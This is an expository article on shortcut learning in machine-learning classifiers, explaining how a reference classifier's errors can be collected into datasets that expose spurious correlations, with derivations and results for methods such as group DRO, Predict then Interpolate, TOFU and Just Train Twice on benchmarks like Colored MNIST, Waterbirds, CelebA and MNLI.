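# Using a classifier's mistakes to build data that reveals shortcut learning

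## Shortcuts, environments and the use of mistakes

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained model to rely on a feature, called a shortcut, that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model should work. Papers on the subject also use the terms spurious correlations, dataset bias and Clever Hans behaviour, the last after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was watching the questioner's face. When a classifier relies on a shortcut, its errors are concentrated on examples where the shortcut and the label disagree. Collecting these examples produces a dataset that should also reveal another model's reliance on the same shortcut.

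The usual example of a shortcut is a network that recognises cows by detecting grass, which appears in most photographs of cows. The network can score well this way, but it misses a cow standing on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as rules that do well on test data from the same distribution as the training data and fail on data from a different one. Splitting a dataset at random into training and test parts cannot reveal them, because most cows in the test part also stand on grass. In a toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, a small network had to tell stars from moons. Every training star was in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with that layout but did no better than guessing on pictures without it. Position,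 shape and the number of white pixels all fit the training data, so nothing in the data identified shape as the intended feature.

Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses birds as its running example. In nature, waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do, so the background is a shortcut for classifying birds but the right feature for classifying habitats. Other shortcuts come only from how people gathered the data, as when a photographer's signature appears on the waterbird pictures and no others.

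In a 2026 case from AI security, the way the data was gathered made a shortcut possible. Companies that run language models want classifiers that flag malicious prompts, which try to hijack the model, get past its safety training or obtain harmful material. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Most of these datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts (six and five datasets respectively, after Fomin merged two of the 18). A classifier can therefore do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, for example by labelling anything that looks like an email from the Enron archive as benign.

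Fomin first used ordinary cross-validation, in which the same datasets supply both training and test prompts. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC (the chance that the classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random benign one) was 0.996. Holding out one whole dataset at a time lowered it to 0.912. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, but Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop in AUC. Switching off the 14 features that looked most dependent on particular datasets changed the AUC by only a tenth of a percentage point, because other features compensated. A gap of 12.5 points also remained on datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts, where knowing the source does not determine the label.

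### Environments and groups

Each of Fomin's datasets is an environment, which is a dataset, or part of one, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use the example of cows and camels to explain why it is useful to keep environments separate. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. If the two collections are shuffled together, the difference is hidden and green is a good predictor of "cow". Keeping them separate shows that the relation between green and the label changes from one country to the other, while the relation between the animal's shape and the label does not. Shape is a core feature, meaning one whose relation to the label is meant to hold in every environment.

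Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, writes this requirement, the invariance principle, as a single conditional independence:

$$Y \perp E \mid \phi(X)$$

Here $Y$ is the label, $X$ the input, $E$ the environment an example came from, and $\phi(X)$ whatever the model extracts from the input. The condition is that once $\phi(X)$ is known, the environment adds no information about the label, which is true of shape but not of green pasture. The principle has held up better as a definition than as the basis for a training method. Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, concedes that there was only limited evidence that the method built on it beats ordinary training.

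Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It picks the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $\ell$ over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

An average can be low while a rare kind of example goes badly wrong. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore cut the data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value (cow on grass, cow on sand, camel on grass, camel on sand), and minimised the loss of whichever group fared worst. This is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. With $n_g$ examples in group $g$:

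$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The corresponding metric is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over the groups. Group DRO requires someone to already know the shortcut and annotate its value on every training example. Several of the constructions built on mistakes try to avoid this requirement by using a biased classifier's errors in place of the annotations.

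### Four test beds

Four datasets recur in this literature. Each has a shortcut that researchers know in advance, so they can check what a method has found.

| Test bed | Label | Shortcut | Where the two conflict in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit 0–4 or 5–9 | red or green digit | 20% of one environment, 10% of the other |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 5% of each class; only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images |
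| CelebA hair colour | blond or dark hair | gender | 1,387 blond men among 162,770 images |
| MNLI with negation words | entailment, neutral or contradiction | a negation word in the second sentence | 1,521 entailments with a negation word among 206,175 pairs |

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from a standard set of handwritten digits. They gave the low digits one label and the high digits the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each image to match its final label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. The digit predicts the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour therefore predicts the label better in training, but only the digit satisfies the invariance principle. An ERM network scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. A network given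 only greyscale images scored 73.0% in the test environment, close to the ceiling of 75%.

Sagawa and colleagues set up the other three. For Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto ocean, lake or forest scenes, and they split the test images of each class evenly between water and land. CelebA contains celebrity faces, few of them blond men. MNLI (also MultiNLI) consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The words *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* appear mostly in contradictions because of a habit of the crowd workers who produced the data. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) count 11,158 contradictions with such a word in the training set, against 1,521 entailments and 1,992 neutral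 pairs. This is the least clean of the four shortcuts, because a word like *never* does affect what a sentence means, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that a model might need negation words to judge entailment.

The ERM networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence averaged 97.3% accuracy on Waterbirds but only 60.0% on its worst group. The corresponding figures were 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MNLI. Newer papers report similarly low worst-group accuracies for such models. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) reports 45.9% on Waterbirds and 43.4% on CelebA for ERM, and *UNMASK* (2026) reports 62.1% on MNLI for the language model BERT, though the worst group there had only 87 test pairs. Group DRO, which uses group labels, reached worst-group accuracies of 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under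 Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). The training set-ups differ between these papers, so their results are only roughly comparable.

### The mistake set

Take a trained classifier $f$, the reference classifier, and a labelled dataset $D$. The mistake set is

$$M_f = \{(x, y) \in D : f(x) \neq y\}$$

and each example in it keeps its true label. Colored MNIST shows why this is informative. Suppose $f$ looks only at colour, and $D$ is 1,000 images from the environment where colour matches the label 90% of the time. Then $M_f$ is the 100 or so images whose colour points to the wrong label, which makes them shortcut-conflicting examples. A second model that also reads colour gets none of them right. A model that reads the digit gets about 75 right, the same rate as on the other 900 images. Nobody had to name colour beforehand.

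In that example, the mistake set is used to test a target model, the model under diagnosis. Researchers can also include the mistakes in training, usually with extra weight, to make a new model less reliant on the shortcut. Or they can work out what the mistakes have in common, then write, photograph or generate new examples like them.

This approach depends on the classifier making mistakes, but a large network may make almost none on its training data. The ERM networks of Sagawa and colleagues correctly classified at least 99.9% of even the worst training group on all three datasets. Lopez-Paz explains how this happens using cows and camels. The network learns that green means cow and beige means camel, which covers most of the images, and it memorises the exceptions. On new images it misclassifies all the cows on beaches and all the camels on grass, so the mistake set matches the set of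 shortcut-conflicting examples. The reference classifier must therefore either make its predictions on data it did not train on or stop training early. After a single pass through Waterbirds, ERM correctly classified only 7.1% of the worst training group, which leaves nearly all of that group in the mistake set.

Another way to expose a shortcut is to alter an input until a model fails. For example, researchers remove frequency bands from an image or add an artefact to a sound recording, then measure the change in accuracy. Adversarial examples, which change a model's prediction through alterations a person would hardly notice, also belong to this family. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* classifies perturbation separately from detection based on a model's errors, and the two approaches rest on different assumptions. Perturbation generally requires some expert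 knowledge of which alterations are worth trying. Detection from errors assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature, and often that the data contain some examples without the shortcut.

Altered inputs and mistake sets also provide different evidence. People create altered inputs by searching for ways to break a model, and the search can end far from any real data. A mistake set, in its basic form, contains only examples already in $D$, and it comes from the errors of $f$, not those of the target model. If the target model fails on the same examples, the two models have something in common.

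A low score on the mistake set may have a cause other than a shortcut. The items may be mislabeled, ambiguous, or hard for every model. On Colored MNIST, even a classifier that read every digit correctly would have a mistake set, made up entirely of images with flipped labels. *SpurLens* (2025) points out that a multimodal language model may err on Waterbirds because the pasted birds look artificial and unlike its training images, rather than because of the background.

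The benchmarks are also open to this doubt. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) trained one model with ERM and another with extra weight on the small groups, which discourages use of the shortcut. They took the log of the ratio between the likelihoods the two models assigned to the correct labels in the worst group. A high value means that the shortcut is a large part of what makes the group hard. The value was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 0.80 for Colored MNIST, but −0.15 for MNLI. On that measure, low accuracy on the worst MNLI group is weak evidence that a model relies on negation words. The measure may be missing something, since group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on MNLI from 66.0% to 77.7% when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early.

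## Mistakes made across two environments: Predict then Interpolate

When a dataset consists of two environments, a classifier can be trained on one and run on the other to collect a mistake set. If the shortcut is very reliable in the first environment but less reliable in the second, the classifier will depend on it too heavily in the second and make errors there. *Predict then Interpolate* (Bao, Chang and Barzilay, 2021) turned these errors into a training algorithm. Later methods have mostly dropped the requirement that the environments be supplied in advance, but this algorithm is simple enough to work through by hand.

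The more obvious approach of running group DRO with the environments as its groups fails when the shortcut predicts the label in both environments. Suppose the shortcut matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. In any mixture of the two, it matches between 80% and 90% of the time, so a model that relies on it does well on every mixture. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues later tried this approach on Colored MNIST in *Discovering Environments with XRM* (2023). Group DRO with the original environments had a worst-group accuracy of 10.1%, the same as ERM.

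### The three stages

Predict then Interpolate (PI) works as follows:

1. For each environment $E_i$, train a classifier $f_i$ on that environment alone.
2. Use $f_i$ to split every other environment $E_j$ into the examples it gets right and the examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a final model to minimise the loss on whichever part has the highest loss.

Two environments give four parts, and $n$ environments give $2n(n-1)$. The third stage runs group DRO on these parts instead of hand-annotated groups, minimising the loss on the worst part. "Interpolate" refers to mixing the parts. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its parts, so it cannot exceed the loss on the worst part. If some mixture breaks the link between the shortcut and the label, the third stage therefore minimises an upper bound on the loss on that mixture, without requiring the mixing weights.

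Diagnosing a target model takes only the first two stages, because the mistake set can already serve as a test.

### A worked example

Bao and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy problem that has a binary label and two binary features. The core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time in both environments. The shortcut agrees with it 100% of the time in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2. Given the label, the two features err independently of each other. Among 1,000 examples from environment 2, the expected counts are:

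| | Core feature matches label | Core feature contradicts label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut matches label | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Shortcut contradicts label | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The classifier $f_1$, trained on environment 1, does not need the core feature, because the shortcut always matches the label there. It outputs the shortcut's value, so in environment 2 it is right on the 900 examples in the first row and wrong on the 100 in the second.

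The shortcut always equals the label among the 900 correct examples, so their correlation is +1, and always equals the opposite label among the 100 mistakes, where the correlation is −1. Giving each mistake nine times the weight of each correct example makes the two sets count equally. The shortcut then matches the label half the time and their correlation is zero, while the core feature still matches the label 80% of the time.

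A target model that uses only the shortcut gets 0 of the 100 mistakes right, while one that uses only the core feature gets 80 right. On environment 2 as a whole, the shortcut-only model is 90% accurate and the core-only model is 80% accurate, so an ordinary test would rank the shortcut-only model higher. Group DRO over the correct set and the mistake set favours the core-only model, because its worst accuracy on either set is 80%, compared with 0% for the shortcut-only model. Bao and colleagues prove that the best model for these two sets ignores the shortcut.

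In this example, $f_2$ can't be used to split environment 1 because it makes no mistakes there. The shortcut is still more reliable than the core feature in environment 2 (90% against 80%), so $f_2$ also relies on the shortcut, which always predicts the correct label in environment 1.

### Why the shortcut reverses

The general result starts from Proposition 1 of the paper. Let $x$ stand for the core feature and the shortcut together, and let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the distributions of the two environments. The proposition assumes a binary label and a classifier $f_1$ that has learned the true conditional probabilities $P_1(y \mid x)$. The distributions of the correct and wrong parts of environment 2 are then

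$$P_2^{\text{right}}(x,y) \propto P_2(x,y)\,P_1(y \mid x), \qquad P_2^{\text{wrong}}(x,y) \propto P_2(x,y)\,P_1(1-y \mid x)$$

and environment 2 is a mixture of them:

$$P_2 = \alpha P_2^{\text{right}} + (1-\alpha) P_2^{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \alpha = \sum_{x,y} P_2(x,y)\,P_1(y \mid x)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability that $f_1$ is right in environment 2, so splitting environment 2 amounts to reweighting it by what $f_1$ learned in environment 1.

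To find out which features predict the label inside the mistake set, divide the formula for $P_2^{\text{wrong}}$ at $y=1$ by the same formula at $y=0$:

$$\frac{P_2^{\text{wrong}}(1 \mid x)}{P_2^{\text{wrong}}(0 \mid x)} = \frac{P_2(1 \mid x)}{P_2(0 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{P_1(0 \mid x)}{P_1(1 \mid x)}$$

Write $L(x)$ for the log-odds of the label, the logarithm of the probability of label 1 over the probability of label 0. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

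$$L_2^{\text{wrong}}(x) = L_2(x) - L_1(x)$$

The mistake set reflects the difference between the two environments. If they are identical, the difference is zero for every $x$, and both labels are equally likely in the mistake set whatever the features are. The mistake set then can't be used to tell which feature is the shortcut.

When the core feature and the shortcut are independent given the label, each adds its own term to the log-odds. The core feature's term is the same in both environments, so it cancels when environment 1's log-odds are subtracted from environment 2's. Suppose the shortcut matches the label 90% of the time in environment 1 and 80% in environment 2, with both labels equally common. Its term, in favour of the label it points to, is $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ in environment 1 and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ in environment 2. In the mistake set its term is $1.39 - 2.20 = -0.81$, so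 the shortcut matches the label only 4 times in 13 (31%) and usually points to the wrong one.

Theorem 1 states this in terms of covariance. Let $S$ be the shortcut, $C$ the core feature and $Y$ the label, and assume that:

- the two labels are equally common in every distribution involved, including the parts;
- $S$ is independent of $C$ given $Y$;
- $\sum_y P_1(s \mid y) = \sum_y P_2(s \mid y)$ for every value $s$, so with balanced labels each shortcut value is equally common in both environments.

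If the shortcut is more strongly tied to the label in environment 1, meaning $\mathrm{Cov}(S,Y;P_1) > \mathrm{Cov}(S,Y;P_2)$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,Y;P_2^{\text{wrong}}) < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(S,Y;P_1^{\text{wrong}}) > 0$$

The shortcut's correlation with the label changes sign only among the mistakes that $f_1$ makes in environment 2. Among the mistakes that $f_2$ makes in environment 1, the terms are subtracted in the opposite order, so the correlation stays positive. Without the independence assumption, Bao and colleagues can bound the two covariances but cannot guarantee their signs.

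The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the final model ignores the shortcut. Bao and colleagues point out that their algorithm minimises only an upper bound on the loss under the balanced mixture, and the bound can be loose. It is loose in the toy example if the parts are weighted as in Proposition 1. In that case $f_2$ does have a mistake set in environment 1, because it gives some probability to the wrong label even when its top prediction is right. The shortcut matches the label on all of this set, but the core feature matches on only 26% of it, because $f_2$ is least confident when the two features disagree. A model that used only the core feature would do worse than chance on this set, so minimising the worst loss over all four parts would not select it.

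### Outright errors can reverse core features too

The proof of Proposition 1 treats $P_1(1-y \mid x)$ as the probability that $f_1$ is wrong. That would be correct if $f_1$ sampled its label from its predicted probabilities. In practice a classifier outputs the most likely label and an example counts as a mistake if that label is wrong, so the mistake set differs from the one the proof assumes.

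With a binary label, every outright mistake satisfies $y = 1 - f_1(x)$. For any feature $Z$, it follows that within the mistake set

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Z, Y) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z, f_1(X))$$

In the mistake set, any feature that the classifier's predictions follow has its relationship with the label reversed, whether it is a shortcut or a core feature. The core feature no longer cancels out.

This does no harm in the toy example, because $f_1$ never used the core feature. It does harm if the shortcut is weaker, matching the label 75% of the time in environment 1 and 60% in environment 2, while the core feature stays at 80%. $f_1$ then always follows the core feature, because that feature is more likely to be right when the two disagree. Among 1,000 examples from environment 2, $f_1$ makes 200 mistakes, and the core feature is wrong on all of them. A target model that uses only the core feature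 therefore scores 0% on these mistakes, while one that uses only the shortcut gets 120 right, or 60%. Someone who used this mistake set to test for shortcut learning would reject the better model.

Weighting by probability gives the correct diagnosis on the same two environments. The shortcut-only model scores 33% on the weighted mistake set and the core-only model scores 55%. But the weights are only reliable if the classifier's probabilities are, and a network that has memorised its training data will assign almost no probability to being wrong. With outright errors, the diagnosis depends on the shortcut being the stronger predictor in the environment where the reference classifier was trained. Colored MNIST meets this condition by design, but natural data has to be checked for it.

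### Experiments with added shortcuts

Bao and colleagues first tested PI on shortcuts they had added themselves. Their version of Colored MNIST has ten classes and ten colours. The label equals the digit 75% of the time, and the colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. They also used beer reviews, where the task is to predict whether the reviewer liked the beer's look, aroma or palate. They appended one of two artificial words to each review, one standing for positive and the other for negative, and the word matched the label at the same three rates.

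The comparison included invariant risk minimization (IRM), Arjovsky and colleagues' method based on the invariance principle, and an "oracle", which is group DRO with the true shortcut values. The table gives test accuracy when settings such as the learning rate are chosen using validation data from the training environments.

| Task | ERM | Group DRO on environments | IRM | PI | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
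| MNIST | 14.3% | 21.1% | 13.1% | 69.7% | 71.6% |
| Beer, look | 61.0% | 62.8% | 63.3% | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| Beer, aroma | 52.0% | 53.4% | 53.3% | 67.4% | 70.0% |
| Beer, palate | 46.7% | 46.4% | 44.1% | 61.5% | 66.3% |

On average, PI beat IRM by 23.9 points. Much of this came from MNIST, where the gap was 56.6 points, compared with 7 to 17 on the beer tasks. IRM did better when the validation data came from the test environment, reaching 45.4% on MNIST and 60% to 66% on the beer tasks, but someone facing an unknown shortcut would not have such data. PI still scored higher with this kind of validation data, reaching 69.4% on MNIST and 74% to 78% on the beer tasks. IRM's search space for settings was also 21 times larger than PI's.

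Bao and colleagues also measured the correlation between shortcut and label in each part of environment 2, after splitting it with the classifier from environment 1:

| Task | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Correct part | Mistake set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Beer, look | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.83 | −0.80 |
| Beer, aroma | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.92 | −0.93 |
| Beer, palate | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.92 |

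The sign reverses in all four cases. The value for MNIST is small, but with ten equally common classes, the correlation computed class by class is only −1/9, or −0.11, even when the colour never matches the label.

The beer results show how outright errors differ from the theory's predictions. For shortcut rates of 90% and 80%, Proposition 1 gives a match rate of 31% in the mistake set and a correlation of about −0.38. The measured correlations are more than twice as strong, as expected if the classifiers rely mostly on the artificial word and only outright errors count as mistakes. The look classifier must also have used the review's own text, because a correlation of −0.80 means that the artificial word pointed to the correct label in about one in ten of its mistakes.

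Bao and colleagues also trained PI on pairs of environments with different match rates for the artificial word, using all 45 pairs of the ten rates from 80% to 89%. Test accuracy on the aroma task rose as the shortcut became weaker overall and as the gap between the two environments widened. The log-odds formula explains the effect of the gap. With rates of 89% and 80%, the word should match the label 33% of the time in the probability-weighted mistake set. With rates of 89% and 88%, it should match 48% of the time, which is hard to tell from chance in a small sample.

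### Experiments with natural environments

In real data, the environments depend on what information was recorded. For hair colour classification in CelebA, Bao and colleagues used photos of women as one environment and photos of men as the other, then checked whether the final model was also robust to attributes not used in training, such as hats or neckties. Their second dataset, ASK2ME, contains abstracts of medical papers, and the task is to classify whether each abstract is informative about cancer risk for carriers of gene mutations. One environment contains the abstracts about breast cancer, and the other contains the rest. For each attribute, they computed worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of attribute and label, and then averaged over attributes.

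| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Group DRO on environments | PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 39 attributes | 60.1% | 78.5% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| ASK2ME, 17 attributes | 54.8% | 57.9% | 67.3% | 74.2% |

Group DRO comes much closer to PI here than on the added shortcuts. Most of PI's lead over group DRO on CelebA comes from one attribute, goatees, where worst-group accuracy was 91.6% with PI and 0% with group DRO. That attribute accounts for about 2.3 of the 2.8 points between their averages, and a gap that large suggests a group with only a few test images. On brown hair, PI did worse than IRM, with 59.8% against 78.2%. PI's lead on ASK2ME is more convincing, since it beat group DRO on 13 of the 17 diseases and did worse on two.

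Unbalanced labels made one of the CelebA splits less useful. About 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. The classifier trained on men predicted dark hair for every woman, so its mistake set contained all the blond women and no one else. Every label in that set is the same, so no feature can correlate with the label there. The split only reproduced two of the groups that group DRO was already using. The classifier trained on women was more useful, and its split of the men gave opposite correlations with the label for 22 of 38 attributes. On ASK2ME, the correlations were opposite for 13 of 15 attributes.

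### What later work found

Later papers clarify when groups built from a classifier's predictions are good enough. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) give two necessary conditions in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* They studied methods that infer groups without given environments and then train for invariance across them, but both conditions also help in judging PI's parts.

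One condition is that no shortcut keeps the same relation to the label in every group. The toy example violates this condition if we add a second shortcut that matches the label 70% of the time, independently of the other features given the label. The classifier $f_1$ ignores this shortcut, so the shortcut matches the label 70% of the time among both the correct examples and the mistakes. A target model that relies on it scores 70% on the mistake set, not far below the core-only model's 80%, because the mistake set only exposes reliance on shortcuts that the reference classifier used. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for invariance training. When two shortcuts differ in strength, splitting the data into a majority and a minority still leaves the best classifier dependent on the weaker one.

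The other condition is that the labels occur in the same proportions in every group. Colored MNIST satisfies it by construction. On MNLI, Chen and colleagues found that one inferred group had 2.87 examples of the first label for each example of the second, and the other had 0.17. The all-blond mistake set in CelebA is a more extreme violation.

*Malign Overfitting* (2022) proves that, in some settings with linear classifiers and two environments, a classifier that fits its training data perfectly cannot be invariant, even if the learning algorithm knows which environment each example came from. PI's final stage therefore needs to stop the model from memorising all of its training data. Bao and colleagues used strong regularisation, and on MNIST their final model reached only 65.0% accuracy on its training data, compared with 83.6% for ERM.

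*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) describes an adversarial method that exploits a difference between environments without using a classifier's mistakes. The paper includes an experiment on Waterbirds with two training environments. In one, 95% of waterbirds were on water and 90% of landbirds were on land. In the other, the rates were 75% and 70%. At test time, both rates fell to 2%. The method nearly eliminated the background shortcut, while the methods compared with it could only interpolate between the two training environments.

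The environments do not have to be given, because they can be inferred from mistakes within the training data. On Colored MNIST, group DRO had failed with the original environments, but Pezeshki and colleagues raised its worst-group accuracy to 69.7% by using inferred ones.

### Carrying the shortcut to a new task

PI needs at least two environments for a task, and often there is only one. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (Bao, Chang and Barzilay, 2022) proposed TOFU ("transfer of unstable features"), a method that uses a related task to identify the unstable features. If photographs of camels and cows from several places show that background is a shortcut, knowing this should also help in classifying sheep and antelopes.

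What counts as a shortcut depends on the task, so an algorithm that sees only inputs and labels from one environment of a new task cannot tell a shortcut from a core feature. Environments from a source task provide the missing information by showing which feature is unreliable.

Reusing a robust model from the source task does not work well. Bao and colleagues trained PI to classify odd digits, where it reached 70.9% accuracy, then froze its features and trained a new output layer on even digits from a single environment. Accuracy on the even digits was 14.4%. The source model's predictions no longer depended on colour, but its features still encoded colour, and the new layer used it.

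TOFU transfers the shortcut instead of the robust model. It runs PI's first two stages on the source task, then compares correct and wrong predictions among examples with the same label. In the toy example, environment 2 has 500 examples with label 1. The shortcut equals 1 in all 450 that $f_1$ gets right and 0 in all 50 that it gets wrong, so two correct examples have the same shortcut value, and a correct and a wrong one have different values. Bao and colleagues prove a general version for averages over large batches, under the assumptions of the sign-reversal theorem and the additional assumption that the shortcut's values are equally common within each part.

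This result tells a network which examples should be close together. Let $A$ and $A'$ be two batches of correct predictions and $B$ a batch of wrong ones, all with the same label, and let $\bar g$ be the average of the network's output over a batch. TOFU trains the network $g$ to minimise the triplet loss

$$\max\left(0,\; \delta + \lVert \bar g(A) - \bar g(A')\rVert^2 - \lVert \bar g(A) - \bar g(B)\rVert^2\right)$$

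where $\delta$ sets how much further apart $A$ and $B$ should be than $A$ and $A'$. The output of $g$ then represents the shortcut, and $g$ can process examples from the new task too. TOFU clusters the new task's examples by this output, separately for each label, and runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. Clustering within each label matters, because otherwise the clusters might follow the label.

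Bao and colleagues tested 12 transfers between related tasks, using digits, beer reviews, medical abstracts and birds. ERM trained only on the new task averaged 55.2% accuracy. Training a new output layer on PI's frozen features averaged 43.7%, and fine-tuning those features averaged 55.8%. The frozen features did better than ERM on the digit and bird tasks, though accuracy on the digits stayed below 20%, and worse on every beer and medical task. TOFU averaged 79.3%, almost the same as the 79.6% of an oracle given the shortcut. TOFU's clusters on the beer reviews closely matched the true shortcut values, scoring 0.90 to 1.00 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match.

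They also tested TOFU on a less artificial transfer in CelebA, from detecting eyeglasses to detecting blond hair, with older and younger people as the source environments. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over 38 other attributes, was 61.0% for ERM, 66.8% for the best competing method and 84.9% for TOFU. TOFU cannot help if the two tasks share no shortcut, and its theory does not cover label noise, although the digit experiments included it.

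Later work supports the premise that a shortcut can survive inside a model's features. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reports that biases planted in a pre-trained model reappeared after fine-tuning, in some settings even when the new task's data did not contain them. A few planted images could be enough to cause this.

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) ran the closest test in *BiasFlow*. They trained a network with group DRO on CelebA hair colour and got a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. When they froze its features and trained a new output layer on the ordinary biased data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, about the same as the 40.0% for ERM. A separate classifier predicted gender from the frozen features with 92.5% accuracy, though Deng and colleagues caution that this does not mean the original output layer was using gender. When they added a penalty that pulled together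 the average features of men and women with the same hair colour, the new layer's worst-group accuracy rose to 64.1%, and the separate classifier still identified gender with 72.2% accuracy.

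## Mistakes on a single training set: Just Train Twice and environment inference

Predict then Interpolate needs a second environment where the first classifier makes mistakes, but most training data come as one undivided set. The mistakes then have to come from the examples the classifier trained on, so researchers either stop its training early or use a network too small to memorise those examples.

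### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed the simplest method of this kind, usually called JTT:

1. Train a reference classifier with ERM for $T$ epochs (passes through the data).
2. Collect the set $E$ of training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model on all the data, counting each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times.

The new model minimises

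$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, JTT is the same as ERM. Liu and colleagues tested JTT on three of the usual test beds and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The shortcut there is any mention of a demographic group, such as women or Muslims, which correlates with toxicity in the training data. They also ran Learning from Failure (LfF), an earlier method by Nam and colleagues that trains a deliberately biased network alongside the final one and keeps updating the weights on the training examples. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

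| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, using group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO on average, but only about half of it on MNLI.

Liu and colleagues then used the group labels to see what was in the error sets. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land were 15.9 times as common among the errors as in the training data. Combining their rates with the group sizes gives the approximate make-up of the whole error set:

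| Group | Training images | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 68 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 135 |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 |

More than half of the errors are waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label. A target model that used only the background would get about 54% of this set right, compared with 0% of a set containing only shortcut-conflicting examples. So the raw error set is a poor test of reliance on the background, even though it works well for retraining. Liu and colleagues suspect that the errors include so many waterbirds on water because of label imbalance, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. Blond women in CelebA are also over-represented, apparently for the same reason.

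The extra waterbirds do help in retraining, because removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every error with a random image from the same group made almost no difference (86.0%), so the benefit comes from the mix of groups rather than the particular images misclassified.

On MNLI, the error set barely isolated the shortcut. Entailment pairs with a negation word were only 1.14 times as common among the errors as in the training data, and neutral pairs with a negation word were 2.2 times as common.

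The method is also sensitive to when the first training run stops. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high for $T$ between 40 and 60 epochs and dropped on either side. Later methods reduce this sensitivity by collecting mistakes on held-out data. Updating the error set during the second run can also lower accuracy. When Liu and colleagues recomputed the set every 10 epochs from the model in training, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50 epochs. They don't explain the difference, but one likely explanation is that the second model relies less on the background, so its errors are less informative about that shortcut.

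JTT does not need group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used them on a validation set to choose $T$ and $\lambda$. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, the Waterbirds result fell to 62.5%. A validation set of only 119 labelled images was enough to reach 86.9%.

### A small network as the reference classifier

Instead of stopping a large network early, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, used a network that could only learn simple features. They reasoned that if a trivial network solves a hard problem, it has probably found a shortcut. Their method therefore starts from the small network's successes and gives those examples less weight when training the large network. The weight of example $i$ is the probability that the small network assigns to a wrong label:

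$$w_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

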